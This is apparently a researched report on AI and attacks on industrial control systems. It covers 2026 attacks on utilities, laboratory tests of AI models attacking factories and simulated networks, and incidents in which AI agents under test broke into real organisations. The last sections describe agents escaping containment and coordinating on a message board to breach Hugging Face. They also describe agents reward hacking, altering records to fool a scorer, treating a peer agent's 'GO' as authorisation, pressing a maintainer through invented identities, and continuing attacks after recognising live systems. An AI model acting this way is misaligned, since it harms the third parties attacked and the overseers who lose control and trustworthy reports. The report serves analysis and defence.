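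The advisory makes the broader claim that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write tools that attack industrial systems, but it gives no figures or comparison to support this. The attackers also built on open-source software that already handles communication with Siemens controllers, so they didn't need AI for much of the specialised work. A model would still help someone who couldn't program to assemble the parts, and help a programmer to revise them quickly. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks says that attackers might once have needed to buy the device or study its manuals first. That plausibly explains how AI saves time and expertise, but nobody has measured the saving for these scripts.

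The agencies mention only known vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and other existing weaknesses. The advisory contains no evidence that AI discovered a new flaw in Siemens products. A plant that installs the available updates, keeps its controllers off the internet and sets passwords is therefore as well protected against an AI-written script as against a human-written one. The agencies also recommend watching for connections at odd hours or from unfamiliar computers. Siemens did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

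Little evidence connects the scripts to the flooded sites and closed pump station of the previous month. Sabin writes that the script targets a type of device that played a key role in the water attacks, which is true of PLCs in general. But as of 30 July the FBI had seen the lockouts only on Rockwell controllers, and the August advisory concerns Siemens controllers and names no attacker. Neither the FBI's July notice nor CISA's alert of the same day mentions AI. The water attackers may have used a model to find controllers or automate the password changes, but they had little need for one. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that exposed controllers with default passwords are "very low-hanging fruit".

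### A British power plant, French freezers and an Illinois dam

Around the time the US water attacks began, hackers broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days. The Telegraph reported the attack on 22 August and attributed it to hackers backed by Iran. According to Sabin, the newspaper also reported that the attack did not affect the country's wider power supply. Mueller has "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents, but he notes that nobody has disclosed the type of plant or the devices involved, so outsiders can't test the link. It is also unclear whether the attackers stopped the plant themselves or staff shut it down as a precaution.

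The French attack did more visible damage. During the night of 11 to 12 October, attackers remotely took over refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss and misused their defrost function. Some set-points reached 50°C. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* cites estimates that the attack affected 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and nearly 100 Coopérative U shops. Many had to throw away fresh and frozen food. The Paris prosecutor opened an inquiry that also covers reports of fires in some installations.

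Danfoss said that most of the affected controllers were old models it no longer updated, according to Alliancy's *Des frigos réglés à 50 °C dans des centaines de supermarchés*. Newer ones were also affected where their owners had not installed current software. In August, the security company Claroty had published flaws in the newer model, including one that let an intruder bypass the login. No public evidence shows how the attackers got in, so it is not publicly known whether they used these flaws.

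The next night, an attack on refrigeration equipment from a manufacturer other than Danfoss forced a Leclerc supermarket in southern France to empty its fridges, according to Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*. France's government cyber-response centre warned that attacks were probably continuing and that a factory reset would not be enough to make a device safe. No source reports who was responsible or suggests that AI was involved.

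In November, Illinois officials reported an "apparent cyberattack" on the Algonquin Dam. Staff acted to prevent unauthorised access and kept the dam running, according to CBS News' *Illinois officials investigating "apparent cyberattack" on Monday at Algonquin Dam*. The state didn't disclose whether the attempt involved the dam's controls or only its office computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Illinois investigates apparent cyberattack on Algonquin Dam on Fox River*. Officials saw no sign of a link to other recent attacks. Until investigators release more, the case adds very little to the evidence about industrial systems.

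| Incident | Effect | Way in | Attribution | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the April advisory | Some disruption at water and other sites | Internet-facing controllers | Formal: hackers affiliated with Iran | None known |
| US water systems, July and August | Lockouts, lost pressure, some flooding, boil-water notices | Exposed controllers, many on cellular modems, with weak or no passwords | Iran suspected; no formal US attribution by mid-August | None reported |
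| Siemens controllers, August advisory | Reconnaissance and tool development; no damage reported | Exposed devices, known flaws, weak logins | None | Agencies assert it without showing their grounds |
| British power plant | Four-day shutdown | Not disclosed | Press report blames hackers backed by Iran | None reported |
| French supermarkets, October | Spoiled food; reports of fires under investigation | Remote access; exact route unknown | None | None reported |
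| Algonquin Dam, November | Dam kept running | Not disclosed | None | None reported |

### Why small utilities leave controllers exposed

A town's water system may have a well on one side of town, a tower on the other, and a pumping station several miles from the nearest employee. Cellular modems let one operator check all three from a phone instead of driving between them. But if a modem has a public internet address and passes every connection to the PLC, strangers can reach the PLC as easily as the operator can. According to CISA's notice, quoted in CPO Magazine, the July attackers commonly went through PLCs connected directly to such a modem. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) explains that many had no firewall or gateway in between.

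Even a well-run utility can have a controller on the open internet, because it may not know that the modem is there. Vendors and contractors often install one to maintain the equipment remotely, and CISA warns that it may be missing from the utility's records. An ordinary security scan can also miss the modem, because the scan checks the addresses that the utility knows about, while the modem has its own connection through a phone company.

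The FBI describes attackers turning password protection on, which implies that some of the controllers had been running without it. Weak or missing passwords persist partly for practical reasons. A small utility may see a password as a hazard, because an operator who can't find it during a fault can't restore the pump. Several people and companies may also need to log in, and a default password saves them from keeping track of a new one. These arguments made more sense when only someone standing at the cabinet could use the controller. Once a modem connects it to the internet, leaving the password off no longer ensures that operators can get in, because an attacker can set one and lock everyone out.

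Many small utilities also lack money and staff, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026), and have ageing pipes and climate-related problems to deal with. Replacing an obsolete PLC that still runs its pump is hard to justify to a town council. Federal aid programmes help some utilities, but Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Axios that recent federal cuts and uncertainty over grants were leaving communities more exposed.

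The most urgent repairs cost much less than a new controller. Staff can disconnect the modem or put a gateway in front of it, change the password, and keep a clean copy of the controller's program. Some controllers also have a key switch that blocks changes to the program unless someone turns it in person. The FBI recommends leaving that switch in the "run" position. Many utilities will find it harder to discover which of their devices are exposed than to make these repairs.

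In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in sanitary surveys, the regular inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued, among other things, that the EPA had skipped the normal rulemaking process. A court suspended the requirement that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The following month, hackers got into a PLC at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. A group affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack, which caused no major disruption.

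The inspections might have prevented some of the 2026 attacks. States survey most community water systems every three years, so many would have had at least one cybersecurity check by July 2026. An inspector needs no special training to ask whether a controller has a password, but finding an undocumented modem takes more skill, and many sanitary inspectors have no background in control systems. States would also have had to follow up on what their inspectors found. Without the requirement, many small utilities had no federal inspector asking about their controllers before the attacks.

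## Laboratory tests of AI models against industrial systems

US agencies said in August 2026 that attackers had used AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers, but they published nothing that lets outsiders judge how much the AI helped. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the model, record every command and repeat the attack. Two American companies published such tests in October 2026. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy and defence contractor, reported that AI models met all eight goals it set them in a mock factory. Frenos, a security company, reported that three models wrote workable attack plans about nine times out of ten. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run longer attacks on simulated office and industrial networks.

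### From a written plan to a moving machine

A cyber range is a practice network, cut off from real systems, where people or programs can carry out attacks without harming anyone. *GATE*, an academic platform, includes a simulated power plant and waterworks with several PLC-controlled processes. In one of its exercises, an attacker tricks a victim with a fake website, steals plans of the industrial system and then changes a PLC's settings at the power plant.

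Researchers can test a model on a system like the town's pump and tank in three different ways. In a planning test, the model reads a description of the utility's network and lists the steps that would make the tank overflow, and the researchers check the list. In a simulation, the model sends commands to simulated computers, sees what comes back and can try something else when a command fails. In a test on real equipment, a real PLC runs a real motor, and the model has to cope with things a programmer might have left out of the simulation, such as a switch on the cabinet that someone has set to manual.

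A score on one of these tasks can't be converted into a score on another, because a sound plan fails if the first password doesn't work, and a model that plans badly may still get in by trial and error. In all three tasks, a person chooses the goal, so the tests measure what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm, not whether it would attack a system unasked.

### Booz Allen's mock factory

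Booz Allen ran its test in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the testbed had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory. A Greek report, InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), adds that the equipment came from different manufacturers. It also cites The Register as saying that Booz Allen used two models from leading developers but declined to name them.

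The operators told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them general directions. The models got no engineering documents, source code or guidance on industrial systems. They needed human approval before any action that could move equipment. According to InfoCom, they also needed it before every exploit (use of a security weakness).

The models mapped the network, matched devices to known weaknesses, wrote working attack code and moved into the systems that ran production. In the last test, a model took a few minutes to find the robotic arm, gain administrator rights, work out the arm's protected zones and limits of movement, and move it.

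In the SCADA test, a model first altered the wrong version of the operators' display, so nothing changed on the screens. It then looked up which version the control room was using, altered that one and took over the full screen. A model that only writes plans has no chance to make this kind of correction.

The same model found that one SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to all of them and falsify what the operators saw. Stuxnet combined sabotage with normal-looking readings in much the same way. But Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model only inferred this possibility. The test also doesn't show that false readings would have deceived a real operator.

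Another model identified a protective relay that kept sending a request and getting no answer. It marked the relay as critical to safety and worked out how an attacker might pose as the missing device. Help Net Security describes this as a possible attack and doesn't report that the model tried it.

Firewalls, segmentation and security software on the computers slowed the models, blocked some actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got around these obstacles another way. They were also harder to detect when they used the equipment's own protocols and trusted network connections, so Booz Allen recommends monitoring the controllers for changes.

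The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. The test is therefore most relevant to plants that still have default passwords and controllers that accept commands from anyone. The July attacks on water utilities suggest that such plants are not rare.

### Sixteen minutes and eight out of eight

In one run, a model got from the factory's perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes an office-network exercise in which an automated attacker took over the network in six minutes, while the security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. If the factory's defenders took as long and got their first alert as the attack began, the model would have reached the control zone almost half an hour before they had approval.

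That time is from a single run, and news coverage gives neither the average nor the slowest. It is also unclear whether it includes time the model spent waiting for human approval. If it does, the model worked faster than the figure suggests. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes the model as starting from a compromised perimeter, and a real attacker may need much longer to get that far.

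Reaching the control zone also doesn't guarantee damage. A pump may need hours to overfill a large tank. In Braham, Minnesota, workers had the plant running again long before the water tower could run dry.

The score of eight out of eight is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at each goal. It would almost never meet all eight with one attempt per goal, but with ten independent attempts per goal, it would have about a 97% chance of meeting each one (1 − 0.7^10) and about an 80% chance of meeting them all. Coverage of the test mentions several runs but not how many. A real attacker can also retry, but at a plant with working alarms, each failure gives someone another chance to notice.

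Other tests needed more help from people. Anthropic describes one from summer 2025, in which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a simulated water plant. The researchers had built some of the attack tools in advance. When one of them failed, the model replaced it with another known technique.

*AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how the security company Forescout tried a model on a real PLC. The researchers had to guide the model heavily, spent more than $500 on its use and ended up with a ruined device. That result would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to control the PLC, but it might be enough for one who only wanted to stop a pump.

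### How Frenos scored attack plans

Frenos tested ten AI models, which it did not name. Six were frontier models, the most advanced commercial ones, and four were open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Two of the open-weight models were American and two were foreign. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives success rates for eight of the ten models.

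| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Each model received information about the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the objective. It had to arrange the actions into a sequence that reached the objective. The researchers then checked whether the plan would have worked in a simulation.

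Frenos (2026) describes a catalogue, made for its commercial product, that lists the conditions an attacker must meet for each action and the possible results. The company may not have used it for this study, but it illustrates how such a check can work. In the pump example, changing the stop level might require access to the SCADA server, which might require a login from the office network. A plan that skipped these steps would fail. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes made such mistakes, leaving out critical steps or assuming access privileges they didn't have.

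The study's 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at complete plans and 576 simulated runs. The success rates in the table refer to complete plans. There were fewer than a quarter as many simulated runs as plans, so unless one run could check several plans, the researchers must have judged most plans another way.

Modest differences in accuracy at each step can produce the very large gap between the three best frontier models and the other three. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 90% of five-step plans (0.98^5), while one that does so 80% of the time completes about 33%.

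Refusals may also explain part of the gap. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), which ranks models by hacking ability, reports that every US frontier developer whose models it tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special access. If Frenos counted refusals as failed plans, a capable model could have scored low because it declined the task. Yeni Şafak interprets the gap between commercial and open-weight models as a sign of different security safeguards, but success rates alone can't show that.

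Refusals also depend on how someone sets up the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a model that declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version tuned for security work did the same task. The attacker at Monterrey also got past Claude's early refusals.

### How much the 90% can bear

Frenos probably split the 2,520 plans unequally among the ten models. An equal split would give each model 252 attempts, but no whole number of successes out of 252 rounds to the published rate of 91.9%. All eight published rates fit if the models with 18.8% and 17.9% made 420 attempts each and the other eight models made 210 each, which also adds up to exactly 2,520. With either 210 or 252 attempts, a 90% success rate has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), where n is the number of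 attempts), so the three best models are too close to rank.

The calculation of sampling error assumes that attempts are independent. Frenos reports both coverage (the share of attack paths on which a model succeeded at least once) and consistency (the share of all attempts that succeeded), so the models tried the same paths more than once. If 210 attempts consisted of ten tries at each of 21 paths, and a model either always or never succeeded on a given path, the study would in effect have only 21 results, and the error would be about 13 points.

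The larger uncertainty, which neither margin covers, is whether the paths Frenos chose resemble those in real plants. Frenos gave the models a correct description of the target and a list of possible actions, while an intruder usually has to discover both. Real networks also have passwords nobody can guess and devices missing from every inventory. These differences could make the real success rate much lower.

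It could also be higher with better software around the model. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas as saying that a more capable set-up "could have given these AI models more of an edge". Frenos didn't measure how much difference this would make.

The best open-weight model's 36.2% success rate may understate its usefulness to an attacker, who could run it several times. If its attempts were independent, five of them would produce at least one valid plan about 89% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the model is likely to fail repeatedly on the same paths. The attacker would also have to work out which of the five plans was valid. Frenos had a simulator for that, but most attackers would have to try the plans on the victim's network.

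### AISI's office and industrial ranges

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The tests were a 32-step attack on an office network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attack brought roughly the same gain in performance, and AISI saw no plateau. An attacker who spends ten times the testers' budget should therefore expect to get further than the tested models did.

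According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, Claude Mythos became the first frontier model to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in May 2026. It reportedly also completed the office range in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

The number of steps is a poor guide to which range is harder. If every step were equally difficult and a model completed each one 98% of the time, it would finish 87% of seven-step attacks and 52% of 32-step attacks. But reportedly, no frontier model had finished the seven-step range before Mythos. Some industrial steps must be much harder for models than the average office step, perhaps because their training data includes less material about industrial protocols.

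AISI built a tougher office range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results published on 1 December. Earlier ranges often contain weaknesses planted for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy had no planted path. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated security software. The models received network access and the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

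OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords. A configuration mistake in the range's router also gave the models an advantage AISI had not intended, because they could pretend to connect from inside the network without first breaking into the machines at its edge. The network was small and had no cloud services and none of the old equipment that real companies accumulate. Old equipment would probably make an attack easier, while cloud-based security tools might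 make it harder.

Zero Energy had no industrial equipment, but it is still relevant to utilities because an intruder in the office network may be able to reach the plant from there. At Monterrey, patching, careful password handling and signed traffic made the office network harder to move through. AISI's result suggests that such measures will be less effective against the newest models, though it doesn't show how much less.

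### What the test conditions leave out

| | Booz Allen | Frenos | AISI's Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real controllers in a mock factory | Target descriptions and a simulator | Simulated office network |
| Active human defenders | None reported | None reported | None |
| Information supplied | Parts of the network, general directions | Target, access, possible actions, objective | Network access and objective |
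| Attempts | Several runs, number not reported | 2,520 plans | All completed runs by two models succeeded; number not reported |
| Measured gain for human attackers | None reported | None reported | Not measured |
| Tester sells related services | Yes | Yes | No |

The lack of active defenders matters most for the slower attacks. A security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened network, ample time if someone was watching. In Booz Allen's run, a team would have had about 16 minutes. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

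The academic project *ot testbed* shows how researchers could add an opponent to such tests. It simulates SCADA systems and PLCs for power, water and manufacturing networks and pits automated attackers against automated defenders. These defenders would still only approximate plant staff, who know that a pump shouldn't start at three in the morning and can drive out to inspect it.

None of the three tests measured uplift. Help Net Security says that one run in the mock factory combined work that previously required several specialists and took days, which is plausible, but the test did not measure it. A controlled comparison would need to test experts and novices separately, because a tool that saves an engineer two days may be no help to someone who can't tell when its answer is wrong.

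Tests with planted weaknesses can also overstate what models can do. In Booz Allen's September tests, models found a planted flaw almost every time, regardless of where the models came from. All nine frontier models then scored zero when asked to find a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web. The newest models may do better, as their inventive work on Zero Energy suggests. But many industrial attacks don't require a new flaw, because a default password or an unauthenticated protocol is enough.

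Both companies benefit if utilities find the results frightening. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security monitoring for industrial systems. In September, Booz Allen (2026) announced that a leading model could carry out a complete network intrusion without human guidance, and launched a product to defend against AI attackers in the same press release. Booz Allen also has a partnership with OpenAI but didn't name the models in the factory test, so outsiders can't tell whether an OpenAI model was among them.

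Frenos sells simulated attacks on industrial networks, much like those in its study (Frenos, 2026). Its chief executive, Brian Proctor, is the expert who called the reconnaissance of Siemens controllers the first half of an attack. This commercial interest doesn't make the results false, and both companies have relevant expertise. But they chose the targets and the measure of success, and other researchers can't repeat a test on unnamed models. Independent replication would be more useful than another test by either company.

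### What they predict about real attacks

The tests give good reason to expect that an attacker with a capable model and a foothold in a poorly protected plant can quickly find the controllers and send them commands. A model would have saved the July attackers little work, but it should help intruders more at plants with some network segmentation and a mixture of unfamiliar equipment, where they previously needed several specialists or a lot of patience.

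The evidence for physical damage is much weaker. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced refrigeration valves open, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder, or someone advising them, must have understood what the valves did.

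By contrast, the developers of malware aimed at Israeli water plants evidently wanted to damage a plant but didn't finish the function for harming the water treatment. An error in the code also made the malware delete itself before it reached that function.

A language model can supply general engineering knowledge, and the model that identified the relay as important had some. Moving a robotic arm under supervision doesn't test whether the model has enough knowledge to destroy a particular machine. To test that, researchers would have to have a model try to damage a realistic process, in a detailed simulator or on expendable equipment. The test would need to include a real plant's mechanical safeguards, such as relief valves and float switches, which would matter as much as the firewalls.

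The tests also can't predict how often attacks will happen, which depends on who wants to attack and which models they can get. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and expects open models with hacking abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. Anyone will be able to run those models on their own computers, where the developer can't screen requests or close an account.

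## AI agents that entered real systems without permission

Laboratory tests of hacking ability rely on a barrier between the AI model and outside computers. In July 2026 that barrier failed at OpenAI, and AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Nobody had told them to. By early August, Anthropic and AISI had disclosed that models had also acted against real organisations during their tests. In each case, testers had asked the models to attack a practice target. There is dispute over how far the models or the testers were responsible for the attacks on real targets.

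### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task gives an agent a program and names a weakness in it. The agent must use the weakness to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

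Some tasks were impossible because the weakness they named didn't let anyone in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI's containment failed when agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-testing organisation METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

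OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were at most about 6% of the total. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in. Contact with the group may have led them to join, but the comparison can't prove it, because agents that were stuck on an impossible task and had a large reasoning budget were also the most likely to find the board.

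Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also took passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from a single foothold to administrative access on several groups of servers in under 13 hours. On the way, they broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider, and used someone's account at another company to store files.

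Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know whose they were. It also didn't know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed. A victim's logs can show that an attack was automated without showing whether anyone ordered it.

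OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to a group of servers on OpenAI's own research network, which set off the alarm that led to the discovery. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of METR's co-investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a general method for producing the flag for any task. They hesitated to use it because some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, from which they concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent had got its flag and would fail those that had cheated.

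The agents began looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, which led them to seek information about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face seemed likely to have records of other ExploitGym runs. METR concludes that learning about the scorer was the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, although OpenAI's shorter account also describes their concern about the scorer. METR's interpretation better explains why the agents continued for days after they had the flags.

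This reading is also the more troubling one for anyone who runs tests, because an agent that wants to hide a cheat, unlike one that only wants an answer, has a reason to alter the record. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had made the record show a different result from the one its command produced. The alterations METR saw were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automatic scorer and rarely about fooling people. Hiding the cheat was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent obtained its flag.

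The evidence for motive comes from the agents' chain of thought, the working text a model generates before it acts. One agent wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized", and took part. Another noted that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. When a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as permission, although its fellow agent had no authority to give it. A maintenance assistant makes the same mistake when it obeys an instruction planted in a contractor's PDF, but in the agents' case no person had planted the instruction. Some agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

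METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it acknowledges that it made some editorial choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Its conclusion on motive still differs from the emphasis of OpenAI's report, which is some evidence of independence.

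### Missed warnings and later changes

OpenAI had signs of trouble for more than six weeks before the breach. Agents in a training run left the first messages for each other on 12 May, and by late May an internal team had noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. Engineers repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents had a new message board.

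The problem also began before the test, during training, when a model is rewarded for completing a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did. OpenAI found that some agents had completed training tasks by breaking out of their intended limits and had still received the reward. This behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

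After the breach, OpenAI locked away the main model and delayed its largest training runs. It strengthened the separation between test machines, the internet and its internal networks. An automatic monitor must now read the chain of thought in every training run or evaluation in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

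OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would do against something new. The 30-minute rule should help with a different weakness, which is that people saw the warnings in May and June and let the agents continue.

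### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

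The tasks resembled OpenAI's. Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that the network was a simulation with no internet access. But internet access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude didn't need to defeat any containment, and it got into the real systems by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords.

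In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but it never stopped because of this. In two runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

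Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that if the internet were real, this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

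An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. When it found that the application ran in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real company when it can. The review covered every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in most of them Claude may have found its practice target and had no reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic points out that its newest model behaved best, but warns that three different accidents are not a controlled comparison.

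Anthropic judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The judgement fits the research model well. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the false statement about internet access explains why the model began its attacks but not why it continued after recognising a live system. Anthropic itself says that how far Mythos 5 went was not ideal behaviour, regardless of what the model believed.

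### The UK institute's 19 actions

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

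In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

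The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions trace back to one agent's sustained effort. The rate of nine runs in 43 therefore overstates how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself.

AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could only succeed by going outside the test, though in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and it wasn't watching the runs live. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no harm in the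 outside world, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a later AISI test of a similar situation, in which everything was simulated, including the maintainers. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the assigned scope.

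OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports the opposite trend, describing Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received 34 flags for higher-severity misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's tasks were ordinary office work, while AISI set a hacking challenge without the usual filters. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. A model that tried no more often than Sol but was much better at hacking would also score higher. Separating these two factors would require the rate of attempts.

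### Sorting the incidents

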